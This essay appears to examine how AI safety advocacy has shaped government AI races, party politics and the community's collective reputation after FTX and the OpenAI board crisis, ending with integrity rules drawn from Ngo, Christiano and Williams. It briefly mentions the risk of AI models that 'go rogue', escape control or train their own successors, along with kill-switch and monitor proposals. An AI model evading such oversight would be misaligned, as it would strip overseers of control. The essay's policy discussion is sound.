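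Two events in 2024 seemed to confirm the fear. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long memo arguing that superintelligence was close and that America had to build it before China. In November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In the discussion of *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter found it hard to take AI safety people's surprise seriously, because they had spent years telling everyone that AGI was imminent and immensely powerful, and naturally some listeners ignored the part about danger. Another doubted that Aschenbrenner's mentors had hoped for an arms race, and compared blaming them to blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

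Ngo, who knew Aschenbrenner personally, thinks Aschenbrenner told himself that the race would happen anyway, and that calling for it would at least get safety ideas to more important people. The reasoning was not new. In *What just happened?*, Ngo says he understands that Dario Amodei pushed to scale up GPT-3 partly to increase OpenAI's lead over China. He also recalls people arguing that an American AGI was more likely to be aligned because the alignment community had more influence in America. If he is right about this history, some people in the community already believed the race argument, and it did not begin with generals who had misunderstood the warnings.

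Warnings that AGI is very close could make this worse. An article in Lawfare argues that if AGI is ten years away, governments have a decade for safety research and building trust between countries, but if they believe it is three years away, they may take desperate steps to build it first. An advocate who stresses urgency to get a law passed may therefore also strengthen the case for racing.

Others think governments were racing without any help. In *davekasten's Shortform*, davekasten argued that governments already believed in AI, if not in AGI, and were doing most of what someone who wanted to accelerate AI would ask for. The timing of US export controls supports this. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, and was concerned much more with weapons and economic power than with superintelligence. Someone in the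 same discussion replied that awareness of the risk would probably slow governments down, but could speed them up if they decided to build AGI first and be careful near the end.

Some invented figures illustrate the disagreement. Suppose an official who learns that AI will be powerful does 1 unit of harm by trying to build it first, and one who also learns that it may escape control does 2 units of good as well. If ten officials accept the first claim but only three accept the second, briefing them does 10 units of harm and 6 of good. But if they would have learned about the power anyway, from using the products or reading about the stock market, the briefings cause only the good. Persuading governments was therefore riskier in 2014, when few officials had thought about AGI, than it is now.

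The US government's behaviour in autumn 2026 doesn't settle the question. In September the heads of the major AI companies asked for a slowdown and federal legislation. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trump called the opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Within a month his administration had set up the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks, including loss of control over models, and started work on a system for reporting incidents. The administration has responded both by racing and by looking into the danger, and putting AI under an intelligence chief could lead to more of either.

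One commenter suggested telling the government that it is in a race to solve alignment, with misaligned AI as one of the competitors. This might appeal to officials, who understand rivalry. But they can count chips and compare test scores, while nobody can yet measure how close anyone is to solving alignment, so the race could easily turn into an ordinary race to build more capable AI.

### Has AI become a party issue?

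Ngo has also argued that people in AI governance allied themselves with the Democrats in a way that alienated Trump's supporters. The later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought that growing attention to AI would divide the parties whatever the AI safety community did. AI has become far more prominent since then, so polls can test that prediction.

Polls show much less partisan division than the reviewer expected. Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, so the gap had closed while AI was getting much more attention. Hashim and colleagues cite a September 2026 poll in which 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity.

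Politicians haven't divided neatly along party lines either. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee on energy and commerce, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A Republican and a Democrat wrote the FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill. During the midterms, a super PAC with Trump's support attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. The parties were partly competing over who would be tougher on the industry.

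However, people can share a worry and still disagree about what to do. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, probably because a Republican was president. Climate change is a discouraging precedent. In 1997, about half of each party told Gallup that global warming had begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. The split came after politicians and campaign groups had taken sides, and it would have been hard to predict from a 1997 poll.

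Some signs of the same process have appeared with AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans over AI in close races. Trump has called the opposition a conspiracy, and the Republicans who lost in November may blame the people who campaigned against them. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. So far the evidence is against the claim that attention to AI must divide voters by party, but 2028 will be a harder test because the Democrats will have had two years to pass laws that Republicans can run against.

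### Too many researchers and too few advocates

Some people inside the community have the opposite complaint, that it has done far too little politics. In 2025 the head of a small lobbying group in Washington counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates at American AI governance organisations, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The count was based on the organisations' websites and some information from LinkedIn. It left out technical alignment researchers, recruiters, government employees and the ten people at the lobbyist's own group.

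The lobbyist compared AI governance to a building site, with advocates as the builders and researchers as the surveyors. A surveyor who makes each of 1,000 builders slightly more efficient is well worth having, but if only two people are on the site, both should be putting up walls. Only people who talk to officials can change what officials do, and a typical research paper is several steps away from any such conversation. Researchers who think they influence policy should ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month, and whether any promised to do something differently.

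Many researchers do some advocacy themselves. The lobbyist allowed for this by assuming they spend 10% of their time on advocacy and are half as effective per hour as professionals. This still leaves about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, nearly three to one.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the best ratio depends on how much each kind of work contributes. Suppose results are proportional to R^r × A^a, where R and A are the numbers of staff in research and advocacy. For a fixed total staff, the best division is R/A = r/a. A ratio of 3.6 would then be right only if 1% more research staff improved results 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocacy staff. That seems unlikely if most of the research never reaches an official. But the formula leaves out opponents. Companies can respond to a hundred new lobbyists by hiring two hundred of their own, as in the contest model,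 and they have less reason to respond to a hundred new papers.

The lobbyist had an interest in the conclusion, because most of the community's donors had refused to fund the group. The estimate leaves out the large British research organisations, and including them would have made the imbalance look worse. The lobbyist's complaint about discretion is harder to dismiss. Some organisations that care mainly about catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks with many interests. Politicians who believe this have no special reason to call them in an AI emergency, and those who don't believe it have a reason to distrust them.

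Ngo partly agrees, although he distrusts political work much more. When a researcher defended a project by saying it might convince politicians to regulate AI, Ngo answered that people can justify almost anything this way. He argued that someone who started from what would change politicians' minds would give such research low priority. The researcher replied that even a simple law, such as a ban on using AI systems less than nine months old for AI research, needs a justification before it can pass. Ngo thought it obvious that a lack of good models of the future had never been what stopped legislatures from acting. He thinks the community hesitates to demand a ban on AI systems improving themselves mainly because it is too close to the companies and afraid of offending them.

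By late November 2026, some people had given up on policy for a different reason. They feared that AI systems would be able to train their own more powerful successors as early as the following summer, before any law could take effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call giving up defeatist and premature in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. California had just published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a new version of the FRONTIER Act covered the risk from AI systems that improve themselves. Legislators who want such rules need people who can explain what a monitor should look for and when a shutdown should begin. Most of those people are researchers, and someone still has to put them in touch with the legislators.

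## How does one group's conduct affect trust in the rest?

A legislator who agrees to meet an AI researcher usually can't check that person's record or motives. But the legislator may remember that someone else who worried about AI exaggerated a danger last year or took money from a fraudster. Collective reputation is the trust outsiders give a member of a group based on what other members have done. One organisation can therefore gain influence while harming its allies. Suppose a group gains 5 units of influence by overstating a test result, and each of the 20 groups in its field, including itself, loses 1 unit of trust as a result. The group has a net gain of 4, while the field as a whole has a net loss of 15.

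### How a group loses its good name

*A Theory of Collective Reputations*, by the economist Jean Tirole (1996), was the first attempt to model how some people's conduct affects trust in the rest of their group. In the model, employers decide whether to trust a stranger with an important job or offer a safer, less valuable one. Some strangers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when they gain from it. Employers find out about past cheating only some of the time. If they always found out, they could ignore the group and judge each person separately. If they never did, nobody would gain by keeping a clean record.

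Honesty and cheating can each become stable in a group. When most members are honest, employers believe a clean record and reward it, so members who might have cheated don't. When most members cheat, a clean record probably means that nobody noticed the cheating, so employers don't reward it. Members who could go either way then cheat, which justifies the employers' distrust.

Tirole (1993, working-paper version) shows how a single lapse can move a group from the good condition to the bad one permanently. Members who have cheated once have less reputation left to protect, so they keep cheating. Employers also suspect innocent newcomers because they can't tell how long anyone has been in the group. If the suspicion will last for years, newcomers gain too little from honesty, so they cheat too, and the next arrivals face the same suspicion. A short clean-up campaign fails because most of the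 people with bad records are still there when it ends.

Trust can be slow to recover even if newcomers behave well, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 members of a movement advise officials, 10 of them habitually mislead people, and officials catch half of those 10. Of the 95 advisers who haven't been caught, 90 are honest, so an official can be about 95% sure that any one of them is honest. Then a crisis tempts 50 of the honest advisers into misleading people as well, and they don't stop. If officials again catch half of those who mislead, 70 advisers remain uncaught but only 40 of them, or 57%, are honest. An official who wants to be 75% sure will stop listening to all 70. Unless officials catch more of the misleading advisers, 50 honest newcomers would have to join before the share reached 75% again.

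If a tenth of the advisers leave each year, and nine in ten of their replacements are honest without being rewarded for it, the figure passes 75% again after five years. An official who wants to be 90% sure has to wait 18 years.

Tirole also considers a firm whose customers never learn which worker made their car. Such a firm can protect its reputation by dismissing careless workers, but nobody can dismiss a member of the AI safety community. On the other hand, outsiders forget a great deal, which the model leaves out.

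### The unilateralist's curse

Members can damage a shared reputation without cheating. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several people could each take some action alone, and all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether the action would help. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but only one had to think it was a good idea. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

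Suppose 20 groups are each considering a harmful action, such as publishing a frightening demonstration that will mostly help hackers. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%. With five groups it would be about 23%, and with 50 about 92%.

In this example, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, even though no group is biased or selfish. The calculation depends on the groups making mistakes independently. Organisations that share a funder and whose staff read the same forum will tend to be wrong together, which lowers the chance that any of them acts wrongly but means that several may do so at once.

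Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups in this position become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by comparing evidence or voting. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would believe about the action if it knew that all the others had decided against it. In one version of their model, each of four groups should act only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than doing nothing.

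When one group acts anyway and it goes badly, outsiders may not know that the other 19 declined, so those groups lose trust even though they made the right decision.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been among the best-known effective altruists. His foundation had funded AI safety work, his political committee had supported Carrick Flynn, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic.

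Much of the harm from FTX's collapse was financial rather than reputational. Customers lost access to their savings, and organisations lost grants they were counting on. In the accounts that *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* gathered from people raising money for effective altruism in 2023, the biggest effect by far was the loss of FTX Foundation funding. That funding would have disappeared even if nobody had blamed effective altruism for the fraud.

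The harm by association is harder to measure, and the available surveys covered effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety. The largest effect they found was among the movement's own members. For *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, Moss and Sleegers surveyed 1,312 people in December 2022 about FTX's collapse. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being a month earlier. Some 31% had substantially lost trust in the community's leaders or public figures, and 38% were less likely to associate with it. Only 25% said the crisis had given them concerns about its principles.

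The half-point drop may understate the dissatisfaction, because people who are very unhappy with a movement tend to leave it and stop answering its surveys. A year later, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* reported satisfaction of 6.77, down from 6.99 just after the collapse. This second survey had only 398 respondents, 31% of whom had stopped using the name "effective altruism" while still promoting its ideas or projects.

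After FTX collapsed, behaviour towards effective altruism changed more than opinions of it did. According to *How has FTX’s collapse impacted EA? (2023)*, the number of people pledging each month to give away part of their income fell by about 70%. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. But 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and brings in many new members, seemed largely unaffected. A reader suggested that inflation and falling cryptocurrency prices might explain some of the decline, but the author replied that both had started well before FTX failed, whereas the movement's figures began to fall almost exactly when it did. This timing makes FTX the likely cause, but we can't tell from it how many people were disgusted and how many never heard of the movement because the money for outreach had gone.

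The public hardly noticed. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Judging by how people explained the term, only 1–2% knew what effective altruism was, and about two-thirds of those liked it. Those who also knew about FTX rated effective altruism lower on average than those who didn't (4.4 against 5.6). That comparison probably rests on a few dozen people, and people who follow financial scandals may be more suspicious in general. Awareness of FTX had fallen from 19% to 16% since the previous summer.

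Results among students were similar. Of 233 who had come across effective altruism, 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what it was or where they had heard of it. One commenter pointed out that this count would leave out any student who thought less of the movement because of FTX but didn't mention it.

For AI safety, the opinions of a few hundred officials matter more than those of most students. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* mentions claims that the scandal especially alarmed people who work in policy, but it gives no figures, and nobody seems to have published a survey of this group.

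Within the movement, the slump lasted about two years. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum* reports that the number of people taking part in its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate falls in 2023 and 2024. Some of the earlier fall was deliberate, because the centre had decided not to try to grow the movement in 2024, as its *Stewardship* strategy explains. The movement did much better than Tirole's model would suggest. The model applies best where outsiders deal with a group repeatedly and remember its past, and most Americans do neither with effective altruists.

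### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors responsible were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever. They gave no examples of what Altman had done. Sutskever soon joined the staff threatening to leave, and the board took Altman back.

Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, and without a better explanation, many people took that as the reason. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' belief in it. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner has since said that Altman withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it.

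The direct harm to AI safety was serious. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and everyone at the company learned that the board could not remove Altman against the wishes of staff and investors. This harm would have occurred even if nobody had heard of effective altruism. The harm by association fell on people who had no part in the decision. For example, executives at another company who might have considered a safety researcher for its board could now wonder whether that person would try to dismiss them.

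Only one survey seems to have measured any of this, and its respondents were insiders. Rethink Priorities began its follow-up survey less than three weeks after Altman's return. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with effective altruism, 4% named the OpenAI crisis as a very important reason, compared with 13% for FTX. Some of those roughly dozen people may have been angry that the board gave in. The survey did not measure what executives or officials thought, or how long they held those views.

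Altman's dismissal only partly fits the unilateralist's curse. No single director could have removed him, so the board had already held the kind of vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But failure would also harm people who had no vote. If the directors had consulted a few people elsewhere in AI safety, someone might have asked what they would do if the staff threatened to leave. They probably couldn't have consulted many people without Altman finding out.

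### Is it one community?

Khosla's complaint assumed that the directors acted as members of a movement. Commenters on Ngo's 2024 essay about AI safety's pursuit of power discussed whether AI safety is a single movement. One doubted that "community" was the right word for people as varied as Yoshua Bengio and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and suggested that Ngo meant the San Francisco Bay Area alignment community. Oliver Habryka thought even that description was too broad.

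Ngo had compared the factions to churches whose differences look small to a neighbour of another faith. He added that people sensibly talk about "the US government" as one centre of power although Republicans and Democrats constantly fight over it, and about "big tech" although the companies compete fiercely. He proposed judging a group's cohesion by how fiercely its factions fight and how many policies they share. By that standard he thought AI safety was fairly cohesive, since most of its factions support raising awareness of the risk, persuading officials and passing laws.

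Habryka gave stronger evidence of the fighting than Ngo had expected. Habryka said he had spent about 40% of the previous year and a half trying to reform effective altruism and now considered his duty done. He had also tried to get the community to shut down or disappear, such as by urging people to reconsider their ties to it and arguing for various people to lose their jobs. Another participant said this made them less likely to group Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, with the rest. But few legislators will read a long argument between two insiders, as that participant had just done.

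They also disagreed about OpenAI. Habryka assumed they would both treat it as separate, because the effective altruists on its board had never had much influence over it. Ngo wasn't sure. He thought that to somebody who didn't believe in AGI, it would look as if OpenAI and AI safety people had built up power together and then fallen out. OpenAI had once been the most prominent group talking about AI risk, and safety-minded staff had done some of its best capabilities work.

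The label can be very unfair. Someone else in the discussion understood that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, had stopped funding groups like Lightcone partly because its co-founder, Dustin Moskovitz, felt that they damaged his reputation. So Lightcone lost money because of how it reflected on its former funder, yet outsiders could still blame it for that funder's actions. People who had nothing to do with FTX or OpenAI's board have every right to object to sharing the blame for them.

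This objection doesn't refute Ngo's claim, because Ngo is predicting how outsiders will behave, and the prediction can come true even if they are unfair. It is less useful for deciding what anyone should do. Lightcone can't stop a stranger at OpenAI from making a mistake, so telling it that it belongs to a community gives it a share of the blame without any extra control. The prediction also applies mainly to people who know the community exists. On the survey evidence, that means journalists, officials, donors and technology executives much more than voters.

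### Keeping quiet for the sake of the group

People who expect to share the blame for their allies' mistakes have a reason not to mention them. This can affect even people who, unlike the OpenAI staff who were afraid to speak, have no employer to offend. Their silence can also further reduce trust in people who did nothing wrong. In the example of the 100 advisers, half of the misconduct stayed hidden, so after the crisis officials could be only 57% sure that an adviser who looked clean really was. If the advisers had exposed enough of each other's misconduct for officials to learn about 90% of it, only 6 of the 60 offenders would still have looked clean, and officials could have been 87% sure. If the advisers had kept all but 10% of it hidden out of loyalty, officials could have been only 43% sure.

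The example leaves out how speaking up can hurt the group's reputation. Officials in the example already know how common misconduct is, but real officials may learn about it from the exposure and conclude that the group is worse than others who kept quiet. Because this harm comes well before the benefit, silence will often look sensible at the time.

The collapse of FTX may be an example. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* mentions allegations that leaders of effective altruism had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's behaviour. If the allegations are true, acting publicly on the warnings would have led to an embarrassing quarrel with a donor instead of a connection to one of the largest frauds in American history. The leaders' silence after the collapse also did damage. One member wrote that they had lost some trust because leaders stopped communicating, citing legal reasons, and then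 proposed no major changes.

Dropping the name "effective altruism" is a milder way of avoiding blame. It makes sense for someone whose work has little to do with the movement. But it makes people's records harder to follow, and a reporter who finds the connection later can present it as a secret.

The unilateralist's curse gives people another argument against publishing criticism, since one person can do it alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people mostly bring up the curse to stop others from acting. It points out that many admired people acted alone, including Harriet Tubman, and that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubted whether their principle would have done more good than harm in the past. A commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," adding that groups need members who seriously consider that the group is wrong, and that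 pressure to conform discourages this.

That advice works for releasing a dangerous discovery, but less well for criticism, because others can't weigh a criticism they have never heard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse when any one member can block something, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If 20 allied groups must all agree before one of them publishes a useful criticism, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the chance that at least one blocks it is 64%. If the criticism is about one of the 20, that group's chance of objecting is well above 5%.

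## What rules could keep such work from backfiring?

People doing supporting work can't ask everyone's permission before they act, and they often have reasons to deceive themselves. In *What just happened?*, Ngo concludes that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds, or to follow plans that mainly reason backward from large effects on the world. He wants individuals to discuss in public what went wrong, and to use those discussions to decide whom to work for, fund and associate with. He doesn't want a tribunal to enforce his conclusion because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough. He also proposes rules for people who want to keep working on AI, and his earlier essay and his readers suggest others.

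### Deciding for everyone in the same position

Ngo's most general rule is to assume that you are choosing for many more people than yourself. One reason is that others may copy you. Another is that people who think alike tend to reach the same decision even if they never speak to each other, so someone who finds a good argument for taking a job should expect similar people to find it too. The rule also resembles Kant's principle that people should act only in ways they could want everyone to act. Ngo thinks it is worse to underestimate your influence than to overestimate it, because your actions then matter much more than you thought.

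For a doctoral student choosing a research topic, the rule favours questions that reward deep investigation. It counts against topics that help only while few people work on them, or that would do harm if hundreds did.

The main difficulty is deciding who is in the same position. If every student chose agent foundations, nobody would study the models that companies are releasing now. The student could instead "work on whatever you are unusually good at", a principle everyone could follow without crowding into one subject. But the more precisely people describe their situation, the fewer others share it, and a rule that applies to only one person no longer restrains that person. Ngo admits that the rule is crude for people in unusual situations. He recommends applying it too often rather than too rarely, because following it makes people easier to trust, even when they miss a good opportunity.

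### Saying what a decision depends on

Ngo also wants people to state their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their decision if false. They should then admit when events disprove those beliefs, or announce that their reasons have changed. For example, if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, Anthropic's staff and the alignment community would have found it easier to respond when the company began to push the frontier. Ngo prefers statements from individuals because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

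Companies have made written commitments of this kind, and *did the alignment community underestimate its power* compares several. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger for this would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Google DeepMind's framework lets the company judge that a release adds little risk if rivals' models are about as capable and have few protections, so reasoning about marginal risk is part of the policy. Anthropic had something like a commitment not to release models more capable than its rivals', but abandoned it in June 2024. In 2026 it also backtracked on a promise not to release dangerous models.

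The same reply suggests the companies should have adopted one shared threshold. An independent body would run a set of capability tests, and once any model reached an agreed score, every company would stop training substantially stronger models until it had met certain safety conditions. No company could weaken the threshold without public notice and the others' agreement. This would have been easier to enforce than OpenAI's charter, because a test score is less open to argument than a rival's chance of building AGI within two years. The reply says the campaigners probably lacked the power to make the companies adopt it.

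People who state their cruxes can also be penalised for it. Christiano wrote down in detail why he worked on human feedback, and Ngo criticises him more than he criticises colleagues who wrote little. Ngo is grateful for the record and warns readers that others influenced events in ways that are harder to trace. But an ambitious researcher could easily conclude that writing nothing is safer.

People can also choose cruxes that are hard to check. One of Ngo's is that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and people of high integrity do it. Readers may disagree about who has integrity, so they can't easily test whether he has kept to that standard. A promise to resign if the company releases a model against its safety team's advice would be much easier to check.

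### Giving something up

Ngo thinks that improving the world takes enough integrity to sometimes move away from money, prestige or power. He mentions that MIRI kept its research private by default because it might have helped advance AI capabilities. The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common. As Ngo understands it, Janus avoided publicising it widely for fear of speeding up AI.

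He gives Christiano and Geoffrey Irving only some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, since they exchanged one kind of power for another. He also warns against treating donations or veganism as evidence of integrity, because Bankman-Fried showed that a person can be altruistic without having integrity. It is much better evidence if someone criticises powerful people when few others will. For the head of a nonprofit that tests AI models, the rule might mean refusing a large grant from a company whose models it tests.

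Withholding research can look like giving up prestige or like hoarding an advantage, depending on what an observer already thinks of the group. Ngo had listed efforts to keep research and models private among his examples of power-seeking in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. Sam Marks objected that secrecy also slows science, because other researchers can't build on or correct work they haven't seen.

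### Legitimacy, competence and trust

Ngo advised in 2024 that people prefer work the public accepts as legitimate, and care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already worry about AI. Suppose an organisation can pay for one person in Washington. That person could be an ally placed in a friendly senator's office, or someone who answers any office's questions about AI and publishes the answers. The second option gives the organisation less control over what any one senator does, but an investigating reporter will find little to expose, and the work can continue after any one senator loses an election.

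Competence can be dangerous in someone with the wrong aim. A very able official who wants America to build superintelligence first will probably get it built faster than a mediocre official with the same goal. Ngo expects capable people to grow more cautious, which is plausible for officials who have time to learn, but an organisation choosing whom to help should at least ask what they would do now.

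Another of Ngo's rules is to reason backward only to outcomes that are good under many different assumptions. In AI governance, his candidate is justified trust between key actors. Trust helps governments agree to slow down if alignment is hard, and makes them less likely to fight over who controls the resulting AI if it is easy. The trust has to be justified because a government that trusts a rival without checking could lose everything if the rival cheats. The rule would favour, for example, letting American and Chinese inspectors count chips in each other's data centres over helping either country gain a secret lead.

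Ngo criticises *AI 2040*, a set of scenarios and plans for the future of AI, for treating a race between the two countries as the default and so making the alternative "seem naive". The reply that compares company commitments counters that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963. It also notes that Anthropic's attempt to start a "race to the top" led to weaker safety policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not to comparable restraint at xAI.

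The history shows that rivals can reach an agreement they can verify, since each side could detect most of the other's forbidden tests from a distance. It also suggests that they may need a frightening crisis first, and people planning for AI can't count on surviving one.

### Ordinary morality and Christiano's test

Some people prefer the rules that parents teach their children. The commenter who appealed to a five-year-old's sense of right and wrong wanted people to tell the truth and to avoid speeding up AI capabilities or founding companies that do. The commenter argued that AI safety's elaborate strategies had done no better than these simple rules would have.

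Ordinary honesty would also forbid joining a company in order to sabotage it. A commenter on *What just happened?* warned that such plans make people more suspicious of one another. But simple rules aren't enough to determine whether a particular experiment speeds up capabilities, so many difficult decisions still require judgement.

According to Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally*, Christiano was trying to solve the problem that judging actions by their consequences often seems to favour tricking people for the greater good. Christiano's answer, in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016), is to keep judging actions by their consequences, but to imagine that everyone learns what kind of person he is from each of his choices.

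Suppose a friend has told him a secret, and sharing it would do some good. He considers what the friend would have done knowing in advance that he would share it. The friend would probably have said nothing, and he counts that against sharing the secret even though he has already heard it. The same test usually favors keeping promises, but he does not treat them as absolute. He would also probably lie if somebody asked a question and refusing to answer would give the answer away. He thinks rigid promise-keeping is too demanding in one way, since people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them. He also thinks it achieves too little, because someone who keeps only the literal terms of a promise is not much of an ally.

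Christiano argues that the test works even when nobody is likely to catch a betrayal. Suppose people want to deter a betrayal with an expected loss of 5. If they detect it half the time, the penalty must be 10, but if they detect it only 5% of the time, the penalty must be 100. People also tend to treat secret cheating as better evidence of someone's real character, so they may well react that strongly.

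Christiano's essay partly answers Ngo's criticism that the test can excuse silence about an employer. He wants people to be "predictably glad" that they dealt with him, and someone who trusted OpenAI because he worked there might not be glad. But many of the people who trusted OpenAI for that reason had never dealt with him.

Christiano's defence of the test also assumes that people who try to judge his character make no systematic mistakes. Outsiders make such a mistake when they expect any respected safety researcher to speak up about serious problems. Anyone applying the test therefore also needs to ask what people will wrongly conclude from their behaviour, given what those people actually know. A researcher who has good reasons for not criticising an employer could say publicly that they never comment on it, and that nobody should take their silence as approval.

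About six years later, Christiano still endorsed the essay but was less convinced of its conclusions. He had become much more reluctant to retaliate against people who wronged him. He also thought his attempts to justify all moral norms by their consequences had involved some "motivated cognition".

People may trust integrity less when it depends on calculation. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that we have more trust in someone who hates lying than in someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. We also want to know that a friend will help us in a crisis without first calculating whether we are worth it.

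But people can bend simple rules too, by choosing whichever rule or interpretation suits them. One of Ngo's readers answered that shared rules are hard to change. Someone who wants to reinterpret a community's rule has to do so in front of people who remember what it used to mean. But evidence about consequences changes all the time, so a person who wants to join an AI company can present a convenient change of mind as an honest response to new evidence. Shared rules work best when the community agrees on them before anyone is tempted to break them, and words them so that others can spot violations. "Publish every payment you receive from an AI company" is harder to reinterpret than "act with integrity."

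Ngo would go further and treat any appeal to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. One commenter thought such a strict norm would require too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The exception for people who have shown integrity is also risky, because communities tend to see integrity in the members they already like, and this one gave Sam Altman the benefit of the doubt for years.

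### A job offer

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a dilemma that resembles many decisions in AI safety. George, a chemist who badly needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes these weapons, but if he refuses the job, a more zealous chemist will take it. Utilitarians would tell him to accept, and Williams doubted that this could be right. According to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019), Williams complained that utilitarianism makes people responsible for what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity.

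Now suppose a frontier company offers a senior post to a safety researcher who does 3 units of good a year at a nonprofit. She would do 6 units at the company, but if she refuses, the company will hire someone who would do 4. She should refuse, because that leads to a total of 7 units, 3 from her and 4 from the other person. Marginal reasoning and Ngo's rules lead to the same choice in this case, as long as she counts the other candidate's work instead of comparing only 6 with 3.

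They can disagree if the other candidate would do only 1 unit of good. Refusing then leads to 4 units instead of 6, so on the margin she should accept. But suppose 20 researchers receive similar offers, and the company would have to slow down if at least ten refused, because it would struggle to recruit staff and reassure officials. If slowing down is worth 60 units, the results are as follows.

| Researchers who refuse | Good lost from their refusals | Gain from slowing down | Net effect |
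|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | +20 |

If all 20 researchers consider only the effect of their own choice, they all accept and the company carries on. If they all follow Ngo's rule and choose as if for the whole group, they all refuse and gain 20. But if only five follow the rule, those five do harm. Ten refusals would be best, but a rule that has everyone in the same position do the same thing can't determine which ten, so the researchers would do better to talk to one another. If slowing down is worth less than 40, or would happen anyway, Ngo's rule gives a researcher no reason to refuse beyond the effect of her own choice.

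She also has to decide on what terms she would accept. She could write down what would make her leave and show it to friends outside the company. She could refuse to sign any agreement that stops her criticising the company, and save enough money to be able to resign. She should also tell the company her conditions, because hiding them would be dishonest and would make it harder for the company to trust the next safety researcher.

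Marks, who took such a job himself, thinks it is very unlikely that anyone's best option is to help their favourite company win. He still counts the safety teams at AI companies among the good places to work, along with METR, Redwood and government institutes. But he is skeptical of joining to gain political leverage, because he expects employees to lose influence as AI does more of the research, and he says Anthropic's leaders already respond to good arguments. He adds that if they have tricked him about this, they would probably trick a newcomer too. He advises candidates to talk to thoughtful people outside the companies, since staff may give them a selective account.

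Researchers can check their motives by asking whether they would be glad if every AI developer had their research. Marks thinks a person who would be glad is probably not working mainly to put one company ahead. He has been publishing less of his work recently, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable, and admits that this may be a bad sign. He compares researchers like himself to engineers who make weapons more accurate, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that they also make their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and added that such engineers would have trouble publishing too.

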